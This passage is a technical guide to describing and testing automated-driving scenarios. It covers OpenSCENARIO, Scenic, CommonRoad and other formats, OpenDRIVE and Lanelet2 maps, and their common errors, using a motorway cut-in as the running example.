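ASAM's *7.6 Semantics*, written for version 2.0, defines what such a program means without describing how to execute it. The program's meaning is the set of traces it accepts, where a trace is a record of what every actor does during a run. Later versions have kept this approach.

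The composition operators correspond to simple operations on these sets. Leaving aside limits on duration:

- `one_of` accepts a trace if at least one of its members does, which is the union of the members' sets.
- `parallel` with `overlap: equal` accepts a trace if every member accepts all of it, which is the intersection.
- `serial` accepts a trace if someone can cut it into consecutive pieces such that the first member accepts the first piece, the next member the next piece, and so on.

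To check a recorded cut-in, a monitor searches for a time that splits the trace into two parts, each matching one phase of the scenario. Suppose the other car drives in the lane next to the ego vehicle's for ten seconds, crosses the lane marking 30 m ahead of the ego vehicle while driving 25 km/h slower, and holds its speed for another five seconds. Splitting the trace at ten seconds satisfies both phases, so the monitor accepts it.

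The program accepts the trace whether or not the ego then hits the car. Acceptance means only that the intended situation took place; the pass/fail criteria apply afterwards. Suppose the gap must be between 10 and 60 m, and the ego slows down so early that it is still 80 m behind when the 20 seconds of `approach` run out. The program rejects this trace, although nobody drove badly. ASAM notes that the tested vehicle can cause such rejections because the test system doesn't control it. A team should report how many runs it discarded and why. If early braking leads to rejection, the remaining runs over-represent cases in which the driving system did not anticipate the cut-in, and a cautious system may look worse than it is.

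Conditions at the start and end of a phase also don't constrain what happens in between. ASAM gives the example of a vehicle that starts from a standstill and ends the phase at 10 km/h. The program accepts a trace in which the vehicle goes faster than 10 km/h or even reverses on the way, as long as it is at 10 km/h when the phase ends. In the cut-in, the car that slows to 40 km/h may accelerate first unless the scenario explicitly requires steady braking.

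The standard deliberately does not define how a tool picks the next step of a run. One conforming tool may produce a single valid run and another a thousand varied ones, so laboratories that share a program may not run the same tests. The formal definition covers how actions combine, but version 2.0 left the precise meaning of the actions themselves, including `drive()`, to each implementation.

### From abstract to logical to concrete

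ASAM's *6.3 Scenario abstraction* uses the same sets to define the levels of detail. One scenario is a concretisation of another if its set of permitted behaviours is a subset of the other's. An author gets from the abstract to the logical cut-in by adding constraints, and the original program can stay as it is:

```
scenario motorway_cut_in inherits cut_in:
    map.set_map_file("motorway.xodr")
    keep(motorway.min_lanes == 3)
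    keep(cutter.vehicle_category == car)
    keep(from_side == right)
    keep(ego_speed in [90kph..130kph])
    keep(slower_by in [10kph..40kph])
    keep(gap in [10m..60m])

scenario cut_in_30m inherits motorway_cut_in:
    keep(ego_speed == 110kph)
    keep(slower_by == 25kph)
    keep(gap == 30m)
```

The word `inherits` creates a new scenario that contains everything in the old one. Every trace that satisfies `cut_in_30m` also satisfies `motorway_cut_in`, and every trace that satisfies `motorway_cut_in` also satisfies `cut_in`. A cut-in from the left satisfies only the abstract scenario, `cut_in`. A cut-in at 14 m satisfies both `cut_in` and the logical scenario, `motorway_cut_in`, but not `cut_in_30m`.

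This nesting holds as long as the author only adds hard constraints, which a plain `keep` produces. The language also has default constraints, which later lines can override. If the base program contained `keep(default gap == 30m)` and a later one added `keep(gap == 14m)`, the later scenario would look like a more detailed version of the base but accept none of the traces the base accepts.

`cut_in_30m` is not yet concrete, because under ASAM's definition a scenario with even one missing value is still logical. It does not specify the weather, the car models, the length of each phase or the choice inside `one_of`. Fixing these makes the scenario concrete at the level of attributes, but a tool still has to work out each car's path. For example, if `approach` lasts ten seconds and both cars hold their speeds, the slower car has to start 99 m ahead of the ego, because the ego gains 69 m on it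 before the crossing. Only a description that gives every actor's position at every moment is concrete at the level of trajectories, and no one can write that in advance for an ego that makes its own decisions.

ASAM's *9.1 Writing reusable scenarios* advises writing an abstract scenario before a concrete one, even when the requirement names exact values, because someone will almost certainly ask for another variation. It also advises against fixed starting positions. A scenario that starts with the cars at set places cannot follow one that ends with them elsewhere, so two cut-ins in a row become impossible.

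The range in `keep(gap in [10m..60m])` specifies which gaps are possible but not how common they are. ASAM's *Introduction* (2026) notes that OpenSCENARIO DSL has no built-in distribution functions. A tool may choose arbitrarily among the permitted values, so one that returned 10 m a thousand times in a row would conform to the standard. Scenario authors who want realistic frequencies have to call a function written in another programming language, and an annex to the standard shows how. Two tools can then share the scenario only if both can run that function.

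### OpenSCENARIO XML

Other languages make different choices about what to fix. OpenSCENARIO XML, now at version 1.4, is ASAM's older format, and ASAM's *Introduction* describes its main use as "predictable, highly precise scenarios". It works like a stage direction. A scenario file contains a storyboard, and ASAM's *7.2 Storyboard and entities* lists its parts: a section that puts every actor in its starting state, one or more stories, and a trigger that ends the run. Inside a story, events pair an action with the condition that starts it. For the concrete cut-in, the core of the event looks like this, without the elements that enclose each line:

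```
<LaneChangeActionDynamics dynamicsShape="sinusoidal"
    dynamicsDimension="time" value="3.0"/>
<RelativeTargetLane entityRef="ego" value="0"/>

<RelativeDistanceCondition entityRef="ego"
    relativeDistanceType="longitudinal"
    freespace="true" rule="lessThan" value="40.4"/>
```

The car starts moving into the ego's lane when the distance between them falls below 40.4 m, and the lane change takes three seconds. The author had to calculate the 40.4 m because the concrete cut-in requires a distance of 30 m when the car crosses the lane marking, while the trigger uses the distance at the start of the lane change. If the car reaches the marking halfway through, after 1.5 seconds, the ego gains 10.4 m on it in that time. If the ego slows down during those 1.5 seconds, the gap will be larger than the author planned, and nothing in the file reports the difference. However, `freespace="true"`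 specifies that the distance is measured between the vehicles' outer edges, which the DSL version leaves unclear.

A precisely described scenario can still be an easy test. In ASAM's *11.1 Cut-in*, the ego vehicle drives at 100 km/h. Another car starts 100 m behind it in the next lane, drives at 110 km/h, and cuts in once it is 20 m ahead. At constant speeds, the other car takes 43 seconds to reach that point, and it pulls away after cutting in. The example teaches the format well, but the ego vehicle would not hit the other car even if it didn't react.

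In OpenSCENARIO XML, an actor without instructions keeps its lane and speed, according to ASAM's *7.4 Actions*. This default is convenient for background traffic but risky for the ego vehicle. If an engineer forgets to connect the driving software, the simulator keeps the ego in its lane at the same speed, and the result looks like a failure of the system under test.

The format supports variation through a separate file that gives each parameter a list of values, a range or a probability distribution. The older format therefore supports probability better than the newer one. However, it can vary only the values that the author has made into parameters, not the order of events.

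OpenSCENARIO XML's greatest advantage is that many tools read it. Engineers can also draw a scenario on screen and export it to this format, as MathWorks' *Export Driving Scenario to ASAM OpenSCENARIO XML File* shows with a cut-in. But support differs by version. Eclipse's open-source simulation platform openPASS reads version 1.1.1, so a file that uses later features may not run there. The files are also long. *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026) puts a typical scenario at 150–300 lines in XML and 20–50 in the DSL.

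ASAM once planned OpenSCENARIO 2.0 as a superset of the XML format, with a migration path for existing scenarios. It now develops the two standards in parallel, and teams can use them together, for instance by generating concrete XML files from an abstract DSL scenario.

### Scenic

Scenic, which researchers at Berkeley introduced in 2019, starts from probability. A Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes, and each execution draws one scene from it. Later versions added behaviours that unfold over time. The cut-in might contain these lines:

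```
gap = TruncatedNormal(35, 10, 10, 60)   # metres
slower_by = Range(2.8, 11.1)            # metres per second

behavior CutIn(ego_speed):
    do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=ego_speed - slower_by) \
        until (distance from self to ego) < gap
    do LaneChangeBehavior(self.laneSection.laneToLeft,
        target_speed=ego_speed - slower_by)
```

`Range` makes all speed differences between 10 and 40 km/h equally likely. `TruncatedNormal` draws the gap from a bell curve around 35 m with a standard deviation of 10 m, cut off at 10 and 60 m. As in the XML version, the gap is the distance at which the lane change begins. About 6% of gaps drawn from this curve are shorter than 20 m. With `Range(10, 60)` it would be 20%, which would more than triple the expected number of close cut-ins in the same test campaign. The figures in the fragment are invented, and Scenic does not stop an author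 from using invented figures in a real test. The quality of a distribution depends on the traffic recordings behind it.

An author can also add conditions with `require`. Scenic discards scenes that violate them and samples again, which changes the distribution and is slow when few scenes meet the conditions. Scenic has interfaces to several simulators, but it is a research project with its own semantics, and no standards body backs it.

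### CommonRoad and GeoScenario2

CommonRoad, from the Technical University of Munich, serves researchers who compare motion planners, the software that computes a vehicle's path. A file contains a road network, the other road users and a planning problem, which consists of the ego's starting state and a goal region. The car that cuts in is usually a list of states like this one, with one entry for every time step:

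```
<state>
  <position><point><x>99.4</x><y>0.0</y></point></position>
  <orientation><exact>0.0</exact></orientation>
  <time><exact>0</exact></time>
  <velocity><exact>23.6</exact></velocity>
</state>
```

When a CommonRoad scenario lists another car's positions over time, the planner is free to choose how the ego vehicle moves, and two research groups can be sure that they solved the same problem. However, the other car cannot react to the ego. If the ego slows by 10 km/h on the approach, the other car still changes lanes at the same place and time, and the cut-in becomes easier to handle. CommonRoad's developers have therefore linked it to the traffic simulator SUMO, in which other vehicles do respond.

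GeoScenario2 builds its scenarios on OpenStreetMap, the freely editable world map, and gives the other vehicles a simulated driver. An author places each vehicle on the map and assigns it a behaviour tree, a branching set of rules for choosing manoeuvres:

```
<node id='-1' lat='43.5094' lon='-80.5367'>
  <tag k='gs' v='vehicle' />
  <tag k='btype' v='SDV' />
  <tag k='btree' v='motorway_cut_in.btree' />
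</node>
```

In the cut-in example in GeoScenario2's *Using the Model in Practice*, the tree makes the simulated driver wait for a condition before it changes lanes ahead of the ego. The simulated driver reacts to the traffic around it, so the manoeuvre stays closer to the author's intent when the ego behaves unexpectedly. The ego gets only a start and a goal. GeoScenario2's *Ego and the Driving Mission* assumes that the ego always starts parked, which is awkward on a motorway because a car accelerating at 2 m/s² needs 15 seconds and 233 m to reach 110 km/h, and the scenario has to delay the cut-in until then. Attributes can hold ranges, such as `speed="10:30"`, but according to GeoScenario2's *GeoScenario Architecture*, how a range is interpreted depends on the element in which it appears.

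### Languages for regulators

A safety assessor who has to judge whether a test covers the cut-in will get little from a list of coordinates. WMG at the University of Warwick designed a language with two levels for this reason. Level 1 is structured English with a fixed vocabulary, for regulators and safety engineers. Level 2 describes the same scenario in the detail that simulation engineers need. The British standards body BSI published a related specification in 2022, BSI Flex 1889, for describing abstract scenarios in natural language. A cut-in in this manner might read:

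> The ego vehicle drives in the middle lane of a motorway with three lanes. Vehicle 1 drives in the lane to its right, ahead of it and more slowly. Vehicle 1 then changes lanes to the left and cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle.

The text looks like a functional scenario, but its author may use only certain terms, each with one definition. Two readers should therefore understand the text the same way, and software can parse it. An assessor who can't program can still object that the description omits, for example, a lorry behind the ego vehicle. The weakness is that the text must be translated to Level 2 and then to a simulator format, and the assessor who approved the English has to trust that the translation preserves its meaning.

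| Language | Main readers | What the author can leave open | Tool support | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSCENARIO DSL 2.2.0 | Test engineers who program | Almost anything, including the road | Limited, often partial | Only through external functions |
| OpenSCENARIO XML 1.4 | Simulation engineers | Values of declared parameters | Widest | In a separate file |
| Scenic | Researchers who program | Anything with a distribution | Own open-source tool, several simulators | Central to the language |
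| CommonRoad | Researchers in motion planning | The ego's path to its goal | Open-source Python tools | Marginal |
| GeoScenario2 | Researchers who work on maps | The simulated drivers' reactions, some ranges | Own reference software | Not a focus |
| Warwick language, BSI Flex 1889 | Regulators and safety engineers | Most numbers at Level 1 | Needs translation for simulators | Not a focus |

A manufacturer that has to convince an authority and also run thousands of tests will probably need more than one of these. It could sensibly use structured English for the safety case, the DSL for the abstract scenario, and XML for the files the simulator executes. The manufacturer then has to keep the three versions consistent, preferably by generating the XML from the DSL and checking recorded traces against the abstract scenario.

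### What a current compiler can run

Tool support for the DSL is limited. For example, the scenario software for CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, supported the DSL only partially and reported syntax errors on ASAM's final libraries. Gamage and Gamage later built a compiler for version 2.1 that runs scenarios in CARLA.

The compiler parses the text into a tree, then goes through the tree twice to link every name to its definition and check the constraints. Finally, it builds a behaviour tree that CARLA executes step by step. Gamage and Gamage report that it supports `serial`, `parallel` and `one_of`, driving and walking, absolute and relative speeds and positions, events, weather, traffic lights and road friction. They say that pedestrian intent, right of way at junctions and probabilistic weather still need work. They also warn that the program, written in Python, may fall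 behind real time in dense traffic. They plan to add support for the syntax of version 2.2.0.

The compiler has no constraint solver, which makes it simpler and faster but limits what it can do with an abstract scenario. The feature list does not include choosing values from ranges, finding a road that fits a description, or measuring coverage. The demonstration scenario names one of CARLA's maps and gives every speed and distance a definite value. This is arguably a compiler for concrete scenarios, although the language's main attraction is that it can describe abstract ones. Turning an abstract description into runs requires the solvers and search methods of a later stage.

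The demonstration is a cut-in. The ego drives at 35 km/h. A lorry overtakes it, pulls in once the lorry is 10 m ahead, and slows to 25 km/h. The program then makes the ego change lanes and flash its headlights as soon as the gap falls below 12 m. This tests many features of the compiler but no driving software, because the ego's response is scripted.

The listing also shows how tools can differ from the standard. It puts a `drive()` action and a `wait` directive under `one_of` so that the ego cruises until the gap closes, and the compiler ends both as soon as one finishes. Under ASAM's definition, `one_of` accepts a trace if either member does, so the ego could stop cruising at any time without waiting for the gap. The directive `until` expresses the intended meaning. Elsewhere, the listing calculates a target speed by multiplying 35 km/h by 10 km/h. The product of two speeds isn't a speed,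 and ASAM gave the language physical units so that tools could catch such errors. Software that converts both values to metres per second and ignores the units gets 27, which it would treat as 27 m/s, or 97 km/h, a speed plausible enough to go unnoticed.

### Mistakes that pass a syntax check

Contradictory constraints often arise when several people extend the same scenario. The impossible cut-in from beyond the leftmost lane, for example, can result when one engineer adds `lane(1, from: left)` to the ego's modifiers in both phases and another, in a different file, adds `keep(from_side == left)`. Each line is correct on its own, but together they rule out every trace. The standard requires an error when hard constraints cannot all hold, but a tool can report it only if it looks for a solution, which a parser doesn't do.

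Constraints that exclude too many solutions, but not all of them, are harder to find. An engineer might add `keep(ego_speed - slower_by >= 80kph)` because few cars on a motorway drive slower than 80 km/h. Solutions still exist, so tools report no error. But the full speed difference of 40 km/h can now occur only when the ego drives at 120 km/h or more, so the tests lose many of their more dangerous combinations. Engineers can detect this loss with the language's `cover` directive, which records the values used in the runs.

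**Physically impossible ranges** come from setting each range without regard to the others. Suppose an author wants the other car to overtake first and end up 10 m ahead of the ego, and specifies that it starts 0–50 m behind, drives at most 10 km/h faster and finishes the approach in five seconds. It can gain only 13.9 m in that time, so it has to start less than 3.9 m behind, and more than 90% of the starting range leads to no valid run. A tool that samples values without checking them first wastes most of its attempts, and one that searches for solutions will return runs that all begin with the cars nearly side by side. The road can also be too short, since the longest version of the logical cut-in, 28 seconds at 130 km/h, needs just over a kilometre of motorway.

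A run may not match even feasible values exactly. ASAM's *8.8 Movement actions* says that actors that respect physical limits should get as close as possible to their targets, and that the observed motion may differ. A run with a gap of 30.4 m would strictly violate `keep(gap == 30m)`, so teams need to agree on a tolerance before they use a scenario to check recordings.

Built-in collision avoidance can also make a test easier than intended. By default, every actor in the DSL avoids collisions if the simulator has a mechanism for it. The other car might then not cut in at 10 m, and the scenario writer has to add `avoid_collisions(false)` to its modifiers. The writer should also check that the same mechanism is not steering the ego, because the test would then measure the simulator's collision avoidance instead of the driving software's.

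The most damaging mistake is to script the tested vehicle's response. The CARLA demonstration does this openly, but a single line can do it by accident. An author who wants the ego to drive at motorway speed might write `speed([90kph..130kph])` without `at: start`. In version 2.2.0, the tool picks one speed from this range and the ego has to hold it for the entire phase. If the line is in `enter`, the program rejects every trace in which the ego brakes for the car in front. The similar setting `speed_range` lets the speed vary, but still rules out braking below 90 km/h. ASAM's explanation for version 2.0 described the plain range as limits within which the speed could vary, so an old scenario may have become stricter without anyone editing it.

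Conditions on the other car can also constrain the ego. If the scenario had required the other car to be in the ego's lane `at: end` of the phase, the other car would have had to follow an ego that swerved into the next lane to complete its cut-in, because the modifier refers by default to the ego's actual movement. With `track: projected`, the modifier refers instead to where the ego would have been if it had kept its speed and direction from the start of the action. The other car then finishes the manoeuvre in the original lane, and the ego remains free to brake, swerve or do nothing.

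## Connecting scenarios to road maps

The code for the logical cut-in loads its road from a separate file, `motorway.xodr`. ASAM puts whatever stays the same during a run, such as lanes, curves and signs, in the map, and puts the vehicles and what they do in the scenario. Another format, OpenCRG, adds fine detail about the road surface.

Keeping scenarios and maps in separate files saves work because an accurate map is expensive and hundreds of scenarios can share it. One scenario can also run on many maps. But the link between the files can break. If exporting the map again renumbers its roads, a scenario that places a car on road 7 may fail to load, or may load with the car on a different road.

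### How OpenDRIVE describes a road

OpenDRIVE is the usual map format for driving simulation. ASAM (2026) released the current version, 1.9.0, on 19 May. Every OpenDRIVE road has a reference line, a curve on the ground made up of straight pieces, arcs and transitions between them. A point on the road has two coordinates, where s is the distance along the reference line from its start and t is the sideways distance from the line, positive to the left.

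Lanes lie side by side along this line. ASAM's *Introduction to lanes* sets out the numbering: lane 0 has no width and only marks where the count begins, lanes to its left are 1, 2 and so on, and lanes to its right are −1, −2 and so on. On a motorway with right-hand traffic, a mapmaker can draw each carriageway as its own road with the reference line along the left edge. The fast lane is then −1, the middle lane −2 and the slow lane −3. In shortened form, the file looks like this:

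```
<road id="7" length="2000.0" junction="-1">
  <lanes>
    <laneSection s="0.0">
      <center>
        <lane id="0" type="none"/>
      </center>
      <right>
        <lane id="-1" type="driving">
          <width sOffset="0.0" a="3.75" b="0.0" c="0.0" d="0.0"/>
        </lane>
        <!-- lanes -2 and -3 follow in the same form -->
      </right>
    </laneSection>
  </lanes>
</road>
```

The four width values are the coefficients of a polynomial, a + bx + cx² + dx³, where x is the distance from where the entry starts to apply. Here the lane is 3.75 m wide throughout. An acceleration lane that narrows to nothing over 250 m would have a = 3.75 and b = −0.015.

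The number of lanes is constant within a lane section, so a new section starts wherever a lane begins or ends. Lane numbers are valid only within their section. If a fourth lane opens on the left of the motorway, the slow lane's number changes from −3 to −4, and links between the sections identify both numbers as the same strip of road. Where roads meet, a junction contains a short connecting road for every path a vehicle can take from one road to another. Only these connecting roads may have overlapping surfaces. Traffic lights and signs, which OpenDRIVE calls signals, have their own s and t positions beside the road.

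### Placing the two cars

With a ten-second approach, the slower car in the concrete cut-in has to start 99.4 m ahead of the ego. If the ego is in the middle lane and the other car in the slow lane, OpenSCENARIO XML can place them like this:

```
<LanePosition roadId="7" laneId="-2" s="500.0" offset="0.0"/>  <!-- ego -->
<LanePosition roadId="7" laneId="-3" s="599.4" offset="0.0"/>  <!-- other car -->
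```

After ten seconds, the ego vehicle, travelling at 110 km/h, is at s = 805.6 m, and the other car, travelling at 85 km/h, is at s = 835.6 m. These positions refer to the same point on each car, so if both cars are 4.5 m long, the gap between their bumpers is 25.5 m. For a 30 m gap, the other car has to start at s = 603.9 m instead.

The DSL has an equivalent function, `create_odr_point()`, in which the lane is optional. According to ASAM's *Road abstraction classes*, t is measured from the middle of the lane if the author specifies a lane, and from the reference line if not. With `lane_id: "-3"` and `t: 0m`, the other car is in the middle of the slow lane. Without the lane, `t: 0m` puts it on the left edge of the carriageway, and the author would need `t: -9.375m` to return it to the slow lane.

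The direction in which s increases can also differ between the two standards. In the DSL, s always increases in the direction of traffic within a one-way lane. In OpenDRIVE, s follows the reference line, so if the mapmaker drew both carriageways as a single road, s decreases in the direction of traffic on the opposite carriageway. Curves cause a smaller discrepancy, because a difference in s may not equal the distance along the lane. In a right-hand bend with a radius of 300 m, two cars in the middle lane whose s values differ by 30 m are 29.4 m apart, because their lane is on the inside of the reference line. The DSL's `position()` modifier avoids this by measuring along the lane of the car it refers to.

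### Lanelet2

OpenDRIVE divides a whole road into lanes, whereas Lanelet2, an open-source map framework from 2018, builds the road network by joining small pieces. *Generation of Training Data from HD Maps in the Lanelet2 Framework* (2024) says this approach makes complicated junctions easier to represent. The lowest layer of a Lanelet2 map consists of physical things such as lane markings, kerbs and signs. A left and a right boundary form a lanelet, a short section of one lane. Rules such as speed limits and right of way form a further layer of "regulatory elements", and each lanelet refers to the ones that apply to it.

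Traffic rules cannot change within a lanelet. Suppose a limit of 120 km/h begins 1,200 m along the example motorway. In OpenDRIVE, road 7 can remain in one piece, with a sign at s = 1,200 m. In Lanelet2, the mapmaker has to cut all three lanes there, making six lanelets, and the last three refer to the speed limit. Software that knows which lanelet a car is in can then look up the rules directly. This helps driving software and researchers who interpret recorded traffic. *INTERACTION Dataset* (2019), a collection of recordings from several countries, comes with Lanelet2 maps partly because right of way helps to explain why one driver slows before a junction and another doesn't.

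The rules in a Lanelet2 map are incomplete. *Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description (BSSD) of Road Networks for Automated Driving* (2022) points out that the format lacks information about driving in a lane against its intended direction, which a car must do to overtake on a country road. This matters little on a motorway, but a team that wants to check traffic rules formally should find out which rules its map supports.

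### Searching a map for suitable places

Fixed positions tie the cut-in to one stretch of one motorway. The abstract version requires only a road with certain properties, and a tool looks for places that have them. The following lines ask for at least two ordinary driving lanes in the same direction:

```
stretch: lane_section
lanes: uint with:
    keep(it >= 2)
map.number_of_lanes(stretch, lanes, driving,
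    lane_use: normal, directionality: uni_direction)
```

ASAM leaves the search method to the tool. A simple method checks every lane section in the map, discards those that violate a constraint, and uses the lane links to join the remaining neighbours into longer stretches. It then drops every stretch too short for the manoeuvre.

Suppose a 12 km carriageway has three lanes, except between kilometres 5 and 7, where it has two. The logical cut-in scenario requires three lanes and up to about 1 km of road. The search finds two stretches of 5 km, and the ego can start anywhere in the first 4 km of each. That leaves infinitely many starting positions, so the tool has to select some. If it selects 100 at random and tight curves make up 2% of the length, there is a 13% chance that none of the tests takes place in a tight curve. A team that wants to test tight curves should therefore request them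 explicitly.

The main gain is reuse. When a developer extends the ODD to another region, the team loads the new map and runs the same scenarios. Varied locations can also reveal failures that one test road would hide, such as a radar that loses the other car under a steel bridge. The cost is that some places satisfy the constraints and are still useless for the test:

| Place found | Problem for the cut-in | Possible remedy |
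|---|---|---|
| Country road with one lane each way | A plain `min_lanes >= 2` can count both lanes, so the other car would come from the oncoming lane. | Require the same direction. |
| One motorway lane beside a 250 m acceleration lane | The second lane ends before a ten-second approach does. | Count only lanes with normal use. |
| Two-lane ramp with a radius of 200 m | At 110 km/h the sideways acceleration would be 4.7 m/s², so the ego slows down. | Set a minimum radius, if the tool can check it. |
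| Two lanes with a solid line between them | A law-abiding driver would not change lanes there. | Exclude the place, or keep it to test a driver who breaks the rule. |

Some of these problems become visible only when someone looks at the chosen places or notices that most runs there fail to produce a cut-in. Wording can also cause errors. In an example from ASAM, the code requires at least two lanes, but the accompanying explanation reads "more than two lanes". A tool that follows the code will include two-lane roads, which the explanation excludes.

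Well-chosen places can make testing more efficient. Ito and Azumi (2026) used *VAST*, a toolchain for testing driving software in simulation, to place a crossing vehicle at a junction where buildings block the view. By their criteria, 10 of 25 runs came close to a collision when the vehicle started anywhere on the approach after a random delay, compared with 20 of 25 when it started within a band near the junction. But in the restricted runs the vehicle also set off when the ego vehicle approached, and it drove faster, averaging 11.5 m/s instead of 7.5 m/s.

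### Generating a road to fit the scenario

If no mapped road has the required properties, a program can build one. *From Functional to Logical Scenarios* (2019) describes software that turns keywords for the road into an OpenDRIVE file. Each scenario uses a single section of road, so the program can choose the curve and the height profile independently. Five test scenarios covered the software's whole road vocabulary. *Generation of Complex Road Networks Using a Simplified Logical Description* (2020) extends the idea to networks with junctions. In one case, a 32-line description produced an 870-line OpenDRIVE file, and the four roads described became 18. An engineer can change the curve of one road in the short description, and the program recalculates everything that depends on it.

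Generated roads are particularly useful for rare combinations, such as a motorway exit just behind the crest of a hill. Their lane links are also consistent from the start, provided the generator has no bugs. But they tend to lack the irregularities of real roads, such as worn markings, patched asphalt and lanes that widen for no obvious reason, because a generator produces these only if its author thought of them. A cut-in that the ego vehicle handles on a thousand generated roads should therefore also be tested on some surveyed ones.

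### What goes wrong between formats

A test often needs the same road in more than one format, because many simulators read OpenDRIVE while the driving software may use Lanelet2. CommonRoad's tools convert between these two formats. Production cars use other formats. The NDS Association, an industry group for in-car maps, has released a two-way converter between its NDS.Live format and OpenDRIVE.

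Converting a map from OpenDRIVE to lanelets can change the shape of the road, because OpenDRIVE stores a curve as a formula, whereas a lanelet's boundary is a chain of points joined by straight lines. On a curve of radius R with points a distance d apart, the straight lines deviate from the true curve by up to about d²/(8R). On a slip road with a radius of 50 m and a point every 10 m, that is 25 cm, enough to change when a wheel counts as touching the marking. Points every 2 m reduce it to 1 cm.

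Some map converters ignore elevation. In a flat map, a motorway and the road on a bridge above it appear to cross at the same level, so a car on the bridge looks like cross traffic. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Tool for Joint Generation of Formulas and Functions in Rule-Based Verification*, found that CommonRoad's converter did not handle elevation, and added support for it, along with new checks. They tested the checks on 40 artificial maps, 30 of which contained faults such as sudden steps or too little clearance under a bridge. The checks detected every type of fault and raised no false alarms on the ten good maps. *TRACE* (2026), which rebuilds crash sites for the CARLA simulator from OpenStreetMap, does not support tunnels or bridges over other roads, because CARLA's converter assumes a flat world. TRACE checks each converted map by comparing the distances between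 five points before and after conversion, which detects distortion but not missing lanes.

Lane links are another weak point. In *Topological Analysis of OpenDRIVE Models for Advanced Autonomous Vehicle Simulations*, Lógó, Horváth and colleagues (2026) checked four OpenDRIVE maps and found between 2.68 and 3.94 connection errors per road. One was a professional, centimetre-accurate map of a bypass in Karlsruhe. Its 886 lanes fell into 467 groups with no link between them, although the map looked flawless on screen. A simulated car that reaches a lane without a successor typically causes an error or vanishes. If the other car vanishes just before it cuts in, the ego has a clear road and the run may count as a pass. In the search for locations, one missing link at kilometre 3 of the 12 km carriageway would split the first stretch in two and remove about 1 km of possible starting positions.

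These figures probably overstate the damage. The analysis follows only the successor links stored with each lane, but OpenDRIVE stores the paths through a junction in the junction's own record. Even a plain four-way crossing that the team exported from a professional road editor had 3.6 reported errors per road, which suggests that the check is stricter than simulators need.

Maierhofer, Ballnath and Althoff (2023), in *Map Verification and Repairing Using Formalized Map Specifications*, obtained a similar result for lanelets. They checked 671 public CommonRoad maps against 54 rules they had written in formal logic, one of which requires the end of a lanelet to coincide with the start of the next. Only 47 maps satisfied every rule. Their software repaired the other 624 automatically, but a repaired map can still be wrong. To close a gap between two lanelets, the software moves both ends to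 the midpoint. If one end was right and the other was a metre off, both are now half a metre off and the check reports no error.

### Wrong and outdated content

A map can pass every consistency check and still misrepresent the road. *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (He, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes lane-level maps of roads in four German cities, built from open government data. Software calculated the lane boundaries from each road's centre line, number of lanes, width and direction of traffic, as recorded in the data. The maps violated none of the chosen rules. But if the data listed two lanes for a three-lane road, the map would show two lanes and still be consistent.

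*An Open-Source Tool for Reproducible Freeway Network Extraction from OpenStreetMap* (2026) compared motorway data from Orange County, California, with aerial images and counted 20 lane errors, all of them wrong numbers rather than blank entries. Only three errors concerned missing or superfluous ramps. The points where ramps join the motorway were also often slightly out of place. This hardly matters for a model of traffic flow, but it matters a good deal for a scenario in which a car cuts in from a slip road, because the end of the slip road determines when that car has to change lanes. According to *OpenTwinMap* (2025), OpenStreetMap's junctions and lane descriptions are also often incomplete or ambiguous. Laser scans can supply the missing geometry, and *Automated Digital Twin Construction for Highway Scenarios Using LiDAR Point Clouds* (2026) combines them with OpenStreetMap data to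 produce OpenDRIVE maps of motorways and their ramps.

A correct map goes out of date when a construction crew paints temporary lanes. The car's stored map then conflicts with the lanes its sensors detect. ASAM's *OpenX Proposal* on construction sites explains that some tests feed simulated data into the interfaces for both the map and the sensors, and that both sets of data should come from the same OpenDRIVE file, which therefore has to contain the permanent and temporary lanes. A related request, ASAM's *Enable lane change between temporary and permanent lane marked lanes (roadworks/construction sites)*, would let scenario authors make a driver follow the wrong set of markings, which produces an unusual kind of cut-in. Testers can also create an outdated map by running the simulation on the new road and giving the ego vehicle the old map.

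### Live map data

Some systems supplement the stored map with live data, such as the positions of vehicles that roadside sensors can detect but the car cannot. Testing these systems requires positions to be consistent across the scenario, the map and the data feed. Ito and Azumi built their toolchain for such tests, using Scenic to generate scenes and the open-source driving software Autoware to control the ego vehicle. Scenic reads OpenDRIVE maps, but Autoware uses Lanelet2, so they wrote a layer that turns each lanelet's boundaries into an area that Scenic can use. An author can still write "in the intersection" as a condition, and both programs use the same map, which avoids having a converted copy that could become inconsistent with the original.

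They then had a car run a red light at a junction with poor visibility, in 50 runs with live data and 50 without. The ego collided in 39 runs without the data and in 20 with it. Many of the avoided collisions were close calls, as the number of runs that fell below the time-to-collision threshold without a crash rose from 7 to 28. In several of the remaining collisions, the ego braked for a distant car it knew about from the live data, and a nearer car that never gives way hit it from the side.

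The improvement, from 78% to 40%, is a best case because the live data came straight from the simulator, with exact positions and speeds. Ito and Azumi did not model delays, lost messages or stale entries. A car at 40 km/h travels 5.6 m in half a second, so a feed delayed that long would show it more than a car's length behind its real position. To test whether the system can rely on live data, a tester has to add such faults to the scenario.

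### Driving systems that use less map data

Some developers avoid detailed maps and have their cars detect the lanes from camera images while driving. A test of such a system gives the ego no lane map, or only a coarse one for navigation. The test itself still needs the detailed map. The simulator uses it to draw the road for the ego's cameras and to steer the other cars, and a monitor uses it to check whether another car has entered the ego's lane.

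The monitor must not take lane positions from the ego vehicle's own perception. If the ego vehicle perceives its lane half a metre too far to the right, it will drive half a metre off centre and record that it is centred. Only a comparison with an independent map reveals the error. Systems that use detailed maps have a similar problem on a proving ground. If the car and the monitor load the same faulty map file, the car will drive in the wrong position and the monitor will not detect the error.

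In a simulator, the map is correct by definition as long as the visible road is generated from the same file. On a proving ground, someone has to survey the markings, and survey errors limit the accuracy of the verdict. A car that changes lanes in three seconds moves sideways at about 2 m/s as it crosses the marking. If the map places the marking 20 cm from its true position, the monitor registers the crossing 0.1 seconds too early or too late. At a speed difference of 40 km/h, this changes the measured gap by 1.1 m, more than a tenth of the gap in a 10 m cut-in.

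## Turning traffic rules into pass and fail criteria

With an accurate map and a trace, a monitor can determine when the other car crossed the marking and how far ahead it was. It also needs rules to judge whether the ego then responded correctly, and these tend to differ from scenarios in logical form. According to *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), formal traffic rules often use "always", while descriptions of disturbances such as a cut-in rely mainly on "eventually" and "until".

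### From legal text to a formula

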